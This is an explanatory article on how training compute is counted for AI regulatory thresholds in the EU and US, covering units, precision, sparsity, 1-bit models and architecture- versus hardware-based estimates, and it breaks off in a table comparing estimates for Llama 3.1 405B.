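# Shared international conventions for counting training compute

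## Training compute and why counting it needs a convention

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have used it to decide which models need special attention. Once a model's count passes a fixed number, called a compute threshold, its developer takes on legal duties. The count is much less exact than the threshold, because someone has to decide what to treat as one operation, which operations belong to the model, and how to estimate a total that no instrument displays. A counting convention is a written rule that settles these questions, and several conventions exist that settle them differently.

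### Operations and training runs

An operation, or FLOP ("floating-point operation"), is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. Chips often multiply and add in a single step, and this multiply-add counts as two operations. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

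Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At the same rate, roughly a thousand A100s would need a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in EU law. In practice they would need longer, because no large training run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout.

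A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them by repeating one cycle. In the forward pass, the computer runs a piece of text through the model, multiplying and adding at each layer, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It then compares the prediction with the token that came next. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. The parameter update then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run covers trillions of tokens, and the forward and backward passes account for nearly all of its operations.

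Pre-training is the first large training run, on a broad mass of data. Post-training is the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets of examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning there as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

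Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. A developer might have one model write solutions to a million mathematics problems, keep the correct ones and train the next model on them. Generating the data takes forward passes, which can add up to a large number of operations before the new model's training begins.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student is usually smaller and can reach a given level of skill with far fewer operations than it would need without the teacher. Much of the computation went into the teacher, and the convention determines whether any of it counts toward the student's total.

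### Why governments chose compute

A regulator who wants to act before a model is in use has few numbers to go on. Capability tests require a trained model, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until its release. Developers can estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, before the model exists because they have to plan large training runs and allocate chips in advance.

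EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the training compute threshold, even if training has not finished. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run starts and to keep tracking the total afterward.

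Compute also tracks cost. Operations require chips and electricity, which cost money, so a high threshold leaves out university groups and small companies without a separate rule about budgets. The third attraction is that compute is statistically linked to capability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in how a model's average prediction error falls as developers increase compute, data and the number of parameters together. Compute is less closely linked to particular skills. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

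Compute also has more practical advantages. The Commission points out that it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out chips can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model. They recommend using compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold should get a closer look, and tests of the finished model should then determine which precautions it needs. This seems the most defensible use of such a rough measure, but the count still matters a good deal, because a model below the threshold may never get the closer look.

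### The two main thresholds

The lower of the two main thresholds is 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model above this line has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then do the following, in addition to notifying the Commission:

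- test the model, including with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse.

The developer may argue that the model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

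The higher threshold, 10^26, first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the federal government of models above it and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order, but the threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53 uses it to identify the models whose developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents.

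Both thresholds are under pressure to change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25 for large developers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Changing how compute is counted also changes which models the law covers, and it attracts less notice than moving a threshold.

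### Unit, boundary and method

Four documents try to settle, at least in part, how developers should count:

- In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission sets out how it interprets the AI Act and includes an annex on estimating training compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.
- Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, examined the same questions as outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The JRC published their study as the opinion of its authors, not of the Commission. They recommend, for instance, raising the EU threshold to 10^26.
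- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, published a brief on measuring training compute in 2024. Heim and Koessler recommend following it.
- Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier proposed principles for accounting for compute and cost in a 2025 paper.

Lennart Heim co-wrote both the JRC study and the 2024 paper with Koessler, so the two works are not independent opinions where they agree.

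Any count of training compute depends on the choice of unit, boundary and estimation method. The unit is whatever the convention treats as one operation. If a multiply-add counts as one operation rather than two, the total for the same run is half as large. A convention could also weight operations by precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers. The Commission instead tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Heim and Koessler deliberately leave open whether the operations are floating-point or integer (whole-number) ones, reasoning that floating-point arithmetic dominates training today but might not in future.

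A model's training compute depends on which activities are counted. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and everything that comes afterwards. The AI Act uses cumulative training compute, which also includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. What counts also varies within the Commission's guidelines. For the much lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

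Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that scaling laws describe pre-training and not the later stages. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so including fine-tuning would mean updating the count each time.

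The second of these arguments has quickly become weaker. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and wrote that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A boundary that excludes post-training is simple to apply, but it omits work that can greatly affect what the model can do.

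On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家. Readers could not interpret the figure without knowing whether it included post-training. A follow-up post on Twitter made clear that it did, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. An agreed convention on what to count would have made the follow-up unnecessary.

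The method is how the number is calculated once the unit and boundary are fixed. The Commission describes two methods. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed they achieved. An architecture-based estimate works from the model and its data. For a standard large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

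Neither method is exact, so a convention also has to specify how much error it permits. The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate in either direction. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the EU threshold of 10^25. For any reported estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

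### Why differences between countries matter

Suppose two countries both adopt a threshold of 10^26 operations, but one counts only pre-training and the other counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on post-training and 1 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

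| Activities counted | Total | Position against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^25 | Below |
| Pre-training and post-training | 9.5 × 10^25 | Below |
| Pre-training, post-training and synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Above |

The developer has legal duties in the second country but not in the first, even though the model is the same and the rule looks the same. The difference also gives developers a reason to shift work from the activities a country counts to those it leaves out. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates an incentive to follow its letter while evading its purpose.

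Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact details of measurement were not critical, because the compute used for the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% discrepancy equals a little over two months of growth, so if a model falls below a threshold because of how its compute was counted, its successor will exceed it. This argument is reasonable for developers who keep scaling up, but weaker for those who improve their models by other means. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that one leading developer now does much of its work below 10^26. If a developer's successive models stay close to a threshold, differences between conventions can continue to determine whether they exceed it.

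The problem could also spread beyond Europe and the United States. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", which would face stricter safety and security requirements. No common standard is close. Erben and colleagues found no standardised way of measuring training compute across different kinds of model and training. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a research note that European Parliament staff keep up to date.

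For states that want to compare what they are building, or to agree on a limit, the mismatch is more serious than an uneven legal burden. If one government declares a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, counting only pre-training, and another declares one at 1.1 × 10^26, counting everything, the first model could easily have used more compute in total. Converting one figure into the other would require a breakdown of both training efforts by activity, and AI companies usually keep even the total secret for competitive reasons.

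## The unit: what one operation is, and whether precision matters

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so the unit has to be exact there. To produce each output, a layer of a model multiplies every number it receives by a parameter and adds up the products. Each output has its own parameters, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million of them. For each token, the layer performs a million multiplications and 999,000 additions, or about two operations per parameter. The backward pass adds about four more per parameter, which gives the six in the formula for language models.

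Models also do smaller calculations, such as rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. Erben and colleagues leave these out because they make up a tiny share of the total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, the industry guidance from 2024, allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

The numbers can be floating-point (a few significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation) or integers. The Frontier Model Forum counts operations on both. EU law is less clear. The AI Act states its threshold in floating-point operations, and the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision" but doesn't mention integer operations. A developer who trained mainly with integers could argue that those operations don't count. That argument would be weak because the Commission also wants developers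 to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but a shared convention could rule it out in one sentence.

### Zeros and idle parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many blocks of parameters but use only a few for each token. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active on any one token. Nvidia pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. Counting all the parameters gives 6.6 × 10^25, well above it. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, which seems right because the computer does no arithmetic with the others for that token.

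Sparsity can also be much finer, as in Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, where two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. A chip that supports the pattern skips the multiplications by zero. Erben and colleagues again count only the operations on non-zero parameters. For an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, half of them zero, and 10 trillion training tokens, that gives 3 × 10^24 operations instead of 6 × 10^24.

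Their advice is harder to follow when a developer estimates the total from chip time. They recommend using the peak speed for sparse arithmetic, but chipmakers usually advertise a doubled figure that includes the multiplications the chip skips. A developer who uses that figure still counts the zeros. A chip that does not support the sparsity pattern performs every multiplication by zero, so chip time includes them although they add nothing to the model. A convention therefore has to specify whether it counts the operations the model needs, those the chip performs, or those implied by the chip's advertised speed.

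### The equal-count rule

At 16-bit precision, a number can take 65,536 values. The 4-bit floating-point format on Nvidia's recent chips has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each with a plus or minus sign. The chips partly make up for this coarseness by storing a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers.

Developers accept lower precision because it saves time. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's GB200 chips multiply matrices twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and four times as fast at 4 bits. On the newer GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit.

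The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues all count each operation as one, whatever its precision. The Commission gives no reason for this. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the number of operations is the main driver of capability, though it accepts that the work a chip has to do varies with precision. Erben and colleagues write that a model trained with, say, 10^26 operations at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number at 16 bits.

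Comparing 32 and 16 bits is the easy case, because 16 bits already provide ample precision. The rule also needs to hold with fewer bits. By 2025, 8-bit training was widely used, and Nvidia has since pre-trained large models mostly at 4 bits.

### What low precision costs a model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training at low precision is like training a smaller model. They fitted their formula to more than 465 training runs:

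N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here N is the number of parameters, N_eff is the "effective" number of parameters, P is the precision in bits, and γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The formula has a cube because rounding separately damages the parameters, the intermediate results passed between layers, and the values the model stores to refer back to earlier tokens.

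The shape of the curve matters more than the constant. Lowering precision has little effect at first and then a large one. With γ set to 2 purely for illustration, a model keeps 99.9% of its parameters at 16 bits, about 95% at 8 bits, 65% at 4 bits and 6% at 1 bit. Kumar and colleagues concluded that 7 or 8 bits were the best choice for a fixed budget. They estimated that below 4 bits a model would have to be more than four times larger to make up for the loss of precision.

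Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters and saw 26 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards, and better techniques have since moved the steep part of the curve. *QuEST* (2025) presents a method that trains stably even with 1-bit numbers and finds the best trade-off at about 4 bits. However, *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the 2024 formula fits low-bit floating-point training poorly. It also reports that, at low precision, adding data eventually makes a model worse, so a higher operation count past that point means a less capable model.

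Larger experiments are more reassuring. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once at 8 bits and once mostly at 4. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-bit version scored 62.62% and the 4-bit version 62.58%. The 4-bit version was slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding, though Nvidia thought the coding gap might be noise. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training shrank as models grew. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares 4-bit techniques on two medium-sized models, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several more on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much higher each 4-bit model's final loss (its average prediction error) was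 than the comparison model's.

| Source | Model and training data | Compared with | Excess loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 8-bit | slightly above 1.5% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 16-bit | below 0.6% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 55 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | short 16-bit continuations | below 0.4% |
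| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 16-bit | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 3 billion active parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 16-bit | below 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 16-bit | 0.87% to about 4%, depending on the method |

The result for the largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, is the least direct because Nvidia did not train the model a second time at 16 bits. Instead, it copied the model at three points in the run, continued training each copy at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses.

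Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a 1% difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Another experiment in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* provides a rough conversion rate. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two 4-bit formats. The first finished about 1.5% above the 16-bit loss and the second about 2.5% above it. The second format needed 36% more tokens, and so 36% more operations, to match the first. One percentage point of loss therefore corresponded to about a third more compute, which is more than the 30% error the Commission permits. At the same rate, the 0.4% gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra would correspond to about 13% more compute, though the rate may well be different for so large a model.

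The argument for counting operations equally at any precision mostly holds. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit precision with good techniques seems to lose the equivalent of some tens of percent of a model's compute, and perhaps less at large scale. That loss is tolerable when the EU and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and it is far smaller than the fourfold reduction that weighting operations by bits would apply.

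However, "4-bit training" is never entirely 4-bit. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Their successful runs kept the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits, and Nvidia's large runs had similar exceptions. Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips that do 4-bit arithmetic, although some of Agrusa's co-authors work elsewhere.

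Theory also gives some reason for caution. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simplified training process, finds that where rounding happens changes how quickly error falls as compute grows. If the same holds for large language models, low precision could hurt performance more at larger scales, though Nvidia's measurements so far suggest otherwise.

### Weighting operations by bits

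The alternative is to give an operation a weight in proportion to its precision. Kumar and colleagues used such a unit to measure the cost of training:

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

D is the number of training tokens. The formula gives the usual 6 × N × D at 16 bits, half that at 8 bits, and a quarter at 4 bits. American export rules for AI chips also use a bit-weighted measure, total processing performance, but it measures a chip's speed rather than the size of a training run.

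The table shows how the two units differ for one hour of computing on one chip. In its worked examples, the European Commission gives Nvidia's H100 a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which is the chip's speed at 16 bits. At 8 bits the peak is about twice as high. The table assumes the chip achieves 40% of its peak in both cases.

| One H100 for one hour | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
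|---|---|---|
| Operations, counted equally | 1.4 × 10^18 | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| Operations, weighted by bits (16 bits = 1) | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

In practice the weighted totals would be close but not identical, because halving the precision usually gives somewhat less than double the speed. The choice of unit matters for a threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at this rate would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days at 16 bits and 15 days at 8 bits. Under the weighted unit, they would take about 29 days at either precision.

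If operations count equally at every precision, a developer who trains a given model on given data reports the same total whichever number format it uses, so the rule gives no legal reason to prefer one format over another. The drawback is that lower precision makes the threshold cheaper to reach. A company that moves from 16 bits to 4 on the same chip budget can perform four times as many operations, and may cross a threshold it used to stay below. This is the right outcome for a law concerned with capability, because the company can now train a more capable model, but it makes the threshold less effective at sparing small developers.

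Bit-weighting is a better guide to how much hardware and electricity a run takes. It also suits a rule about chip exports, since the buyer decides later which precision to use. As a threshold for models, however, it would discount low-precision training far too much. If Nemotron 3 Ultra had used 4 bits throughout, its weighted total would be about 1.7 × 10^24, a quarter of the equal count, even though such a model seems nearly as good as a 16-bit one.

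The weighted unit has one advantage for states that do not trust each other. Suppose an inspector knows how long a rival's H100s ran and how busy they were, but not which precision they used. The equal count could be between 1.4 × 10^18 and 2.8 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. The weighted total is about the same whichever precision the chips used, so the inspector can estimate it without seeing the training software.

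Even this advantage depends on the chip. The GB300 performs six times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16 in the same time, so its weighted total is 1.5 times as large. The number of bits also depends on the format. Nvidia's 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which makes 4.5 bits per number, while the rival format shares one factor among 32 numbers and comes to 4.25. And because a single run mixes several precisions, a developer would have to record how many operations it performed at each. Counting all operations equally avoids these problems when the developer works from the model's size and data, but an estimate from chip time still depends on precision because it has to use the chip's peak speed at the precision used.

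### One-bit networks

*BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft Research and its academic partners, takes low precision close to its limit. It restricts the parameters in a model's main layers to two values, +1 and −1. Multiplying by one of these either leaves a number unchanged or flips its sign, so the layers need additions but hardly any multiplications.

A later version allows zero as a third value. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. The model averaged 54.2 across a range of tests, against 55.2 for the best conventional model of similar size in the comparison.

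Erben and colleagues say that developers should count all operations equally, but they also suggest that the factor of six in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for a large BitNet model. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a factor of 0.16 would reduce the total from 4.8 × 10^22 operations to 1.3 × 10^21.

They derived the figure from energy use. Wang and colleagues estimated that the matrix multiplications in a 30-billion-parameter model take 7.66 joules in a conventional 16-bit version and 0.20 joules in BitNet. (Erben and colleagues give the unit as picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, but the ratio is the same.) The conventional model uses 38.3 times as much energy, so they divided 6 by 38.3 to get 0.16.

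Energy is a poor substitute for a count of operations because a newer chip can change the energy a calculation uses without changing the number of operations. The same table in Wang and colleagues gives a coefficient of 0.21 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 0.25 for that model on chips made with an older manufacturing process. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) estimates a 71.4-fold energy saving for the three-valued version, which would make the coefficient 0.08.

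The energy figures also describe inference (running a finished model), whereas the six covers training. During training, BitNet keeps a high-precision copy of every parameter, because individual updates are too small to register in a 1-bit number. It also keeps the gradients (the calculated corrections) at high precision.

Ordinary 8-bit arithmetic shows the inconsistency most clearly. By the energy estimates Wang and colleagues used, a 16-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together take 0.50 picojoules on a modern chip, and the 8-bit integer equivalents take 0.077. If energy determined the count, an 8-bit integer operation would count for less than a sixth of a 16-bit floating-point one, which contradicts the equal-count rule even outside 1-bit networks.

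So the two positions are inconsistent, but part of the advice can be kept. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations the computer actually performs, which fits the equal-count rule well. In the forward pass, BitNet drops the multiplications and keeps the additions, leaving one operation per parameter instead of two. Half of the backward pass could save multiplications in the same way, but the other half, which works out the change to each parameter, still needs them. This puts the coefficient between 4 and 5. *Matmul or No Matmul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) points out that attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, still multiplies in the ordinary way, so the coefficient could be slightly higher.

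Even that saving requires a chip that can use it. Ma and colleagues note that current GPUs generally lack fast built-in support for BitNet's mixture of formats. A chip that multiplies by +1 and −1 like any other number still performs all six operations.

With a coefficient of 0.16, a developer could put about 37 times as much training into a 1-bit model before reaching the EU threshold as with the usual coefficient. The test results suggest that using the lower coefficient would be a mistake. Ma and colleagues included MiniCPM, a conventional model with about 2 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, in their comparison. It took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations to train and averaged 42.1 on the tests. Under the lower coefficient, BitNet would have used a tenth of MiniCPM's compute and scored 12 points higher. Better data may explain some of that gap, but the result is much less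 surprising under the usual coefficient. The Commission's guidelines, published the same year, contain no special coefficient for 1-bit models.

Wang and colleagues argued that counting floating-point operations does not suit 1-bit models like theirs, whose computation is mainly integer arithmetic. They plotted loss against the energy used in inference instead. That is a sensible way to compare how efficiently models run, but a threshold meant to identify capable models has a different purpose.

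### Chips that work differently

The examples so far assume chips built to multiply matrices, but FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, builds a chip around tensor contraction, which extends matrix multiplication to arrays with more than two dimensions. If a manufacturer called each contraction one operation, its customers would report totals that were far too small. But a contraction is a sum of products, so anyone who knows the sizes of the arrays can work out how many multiplications and additions it contains.

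Operations are harder to count on analogue chips, which can multiply by passing a current through a resistor and add by joining wires, without separate steps. A convention could assign these chips the number of multiplications and additions that a digital chip would need for the same calculation. This would define an operation by the model's mathematics, so the hardware would not affect the total. But an inspector could no longer work out a count from chip time without a trusted conversion for each type of chip, and perhaps only the manufacturer could supply one.

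A country's total computing capacity also depends on the precision used to count it. A hundred thousand H100s can perform about 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits and 2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, so two governments that want to compare their totals have to agree on the precision first.

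## Estimating the count from the model or from the hardware

The architecture-based and hardware-based estimates both take only a few multiplications, but each depends on choices that can change the total by a third or more. For a model close to a threshold, those choices can determine whether the law applies.

### Six operations per parameter and token

The architecture-based formula appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which measured how language models improve with size, data and compute:

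C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass. The other four belong to the backward pass, because it needs two calculations per parameter and token, each with one multiplication and one addition:

- The computer multiplies the error at the layer's output by the parameter and adds up the products, which gives the error to pass back to the previous layer.
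- It also multiplies the error at the output by the original input and adds the product to a running total. This total determines how the parameter will change.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same reasoning. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing to the count, because it happens once per batch and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

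D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The definition of N is less clear. The Commission defines it as the total number of parameters, but *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers by lookup, without any multiplication. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, gives the dimensions needed to calculate the table's size. The table holds about 0.5% of the parameters in the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, so leaving it out hardly changes N, but it holds about 6.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

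### Where six is the wrong number

Attention takes extra work that grows with the context, meaning the length of text the model handles at once. In each layer, the computer compares every token with all the earlier ones and then combines information from them. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, derives a cost of 6 × S × d × L operations per token. S is the context length in tokens, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and L is the number of layers. With this term, the formula becomes:

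C ≈ 6 × D × (N + S × d × L)

Attention therefore takes as much compute as some number of extra parameters would. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With the 8,192-token context that Meta used for most of the training, attention took as much compute as an extra 17 billion parameters, or about 4% of the model's parameter count. With the 131,072-token context of a later stage, it took as much as an extra 271 billion parameters, or 67%.

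The attention term has two versions. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so half of all possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary. *CWM* leaves that half out. The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it, which makes the term twice as large.

The European Commission's test for when a developer can ignore attention compute seems to contain a mistake. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the Commission's guidelines cite, says this compute is a small part of the total when the model's width is well above one twelfth of the context length. The Commission instead compares one twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with a context of a hundred million tokens, at which attention would account for nearly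 all the compute. Llama 3.1 405B in its long-context stage also passes the Commission's test, but it correctly fails the original one because its width of 16,384 is only 1.5 times one twelfth of the context length.

The formula also fails for models that use the same parameters several times per token. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies "looped" models, which run one block of layers repeatedly. The backward pass can cover only some of the loops to save compute. With T forward loops and B backward loops, each parameter in the block takes 2 × (T + 2B) operations per token. One loop in each direction gives the usual six. Eight forward loops and four backward loops give 32, so the simple formula would leave out more than four fifths of the operations in that block.

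For mixture-of-experts models, the Commission gives the more general rule of multiplying the number of passes by the number of operations in each. It doesn't offer the simple formula for these models, where N has to be the number of active parameters.

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. A frozen parameter doesn't change, so the computer can skip the calculation of how to change it, which leaves four operations instead of six. For a model with frozen parameters, Erben and colleagues give this formula:

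C ≈ (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

If a developer trains 1 billion parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model, the result is 402 billion operations per token instead of 600 billion. Even this is too high when all the frozen layers come before the trained ones, because the error doesn't have to be propagated back through them and each frozen parameter takes only two operations. Erben and colleagues call the trained parameters "active", a word they also use for mixture-of-experts models, so a shared convention would need a separate term for each meaning.

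### Counting from chip time

The hardware-based formula needs no details about the model:

Training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Erben and colleagues put utilisation, the share of their peak speed that chips achieve, at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

Estimating the count from the hardware works for any kind of training, including looped models. However, the estimate includes everything the chips did, so it can't separate activities that count from those that don't. It also misses computation on hardware the developer doesn't control, such as when another company's model generates training data.

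Utilisation is the weakest input. The European Commission assumes 50% in both its worked examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training, 18% when the average includes slow periods after restarts, and 13.7% for a later stage with longer texts. Assuming 50% for Beam's pre-training would overstate its compute almost threefold. Applying the steady 21% to the slow periods as well would overstate the total by about a sixth.

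Developers also tend to calculate utilisation from the model itself. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines "model FLOPs utilisation" as the number of operations the model needs per second, divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. For GPUs, it estimates the operations from the number of active parameters and the dimensions of the model. In its simplest form, utilisation is then:

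(6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak speed)

If a developer puts this utilisation figure into the hardware-based formula, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × N × tokens per second × time, which is 6 × N × D. So a hardware-based estimate that uses the average utilisation over a whole run repeats the architecture-based one, and the agreement between them is no evidence that either is right. An independent estimate needs a utilisation figure from another source. For example, *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses operation counts that the compiler records for Google's TPU chips.

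### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. It trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 3.8 × 10^25.

A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, in which about 5% of the training used the long context, gave 4.06 × 10^25. The formula with the attention term gives almost the same result. If the attention term includes the unnecessary half of the comparisons, the total rises to 4.3 × 10^25. Nvidia seems to include that half in its benchmark instructions for the model. Its figure of 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens is 9% above the simple formula's result, whereas an attention term without that half would add only 4%.

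For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed, when 16,384 of them processed texts of 8,192 tokens. Multiplying the GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by that speed gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 17% more than the simple formula.

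Interruptions to training may explain much of the gap. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include the interruptions, multiplying by 0.9 reduces the estimate to 4.0 × 10^25. The hours may also include post-training, which the count of 15.6 trillion tokens excludes.

| Method | Llama 3.1 405B, operations |
|---|---|
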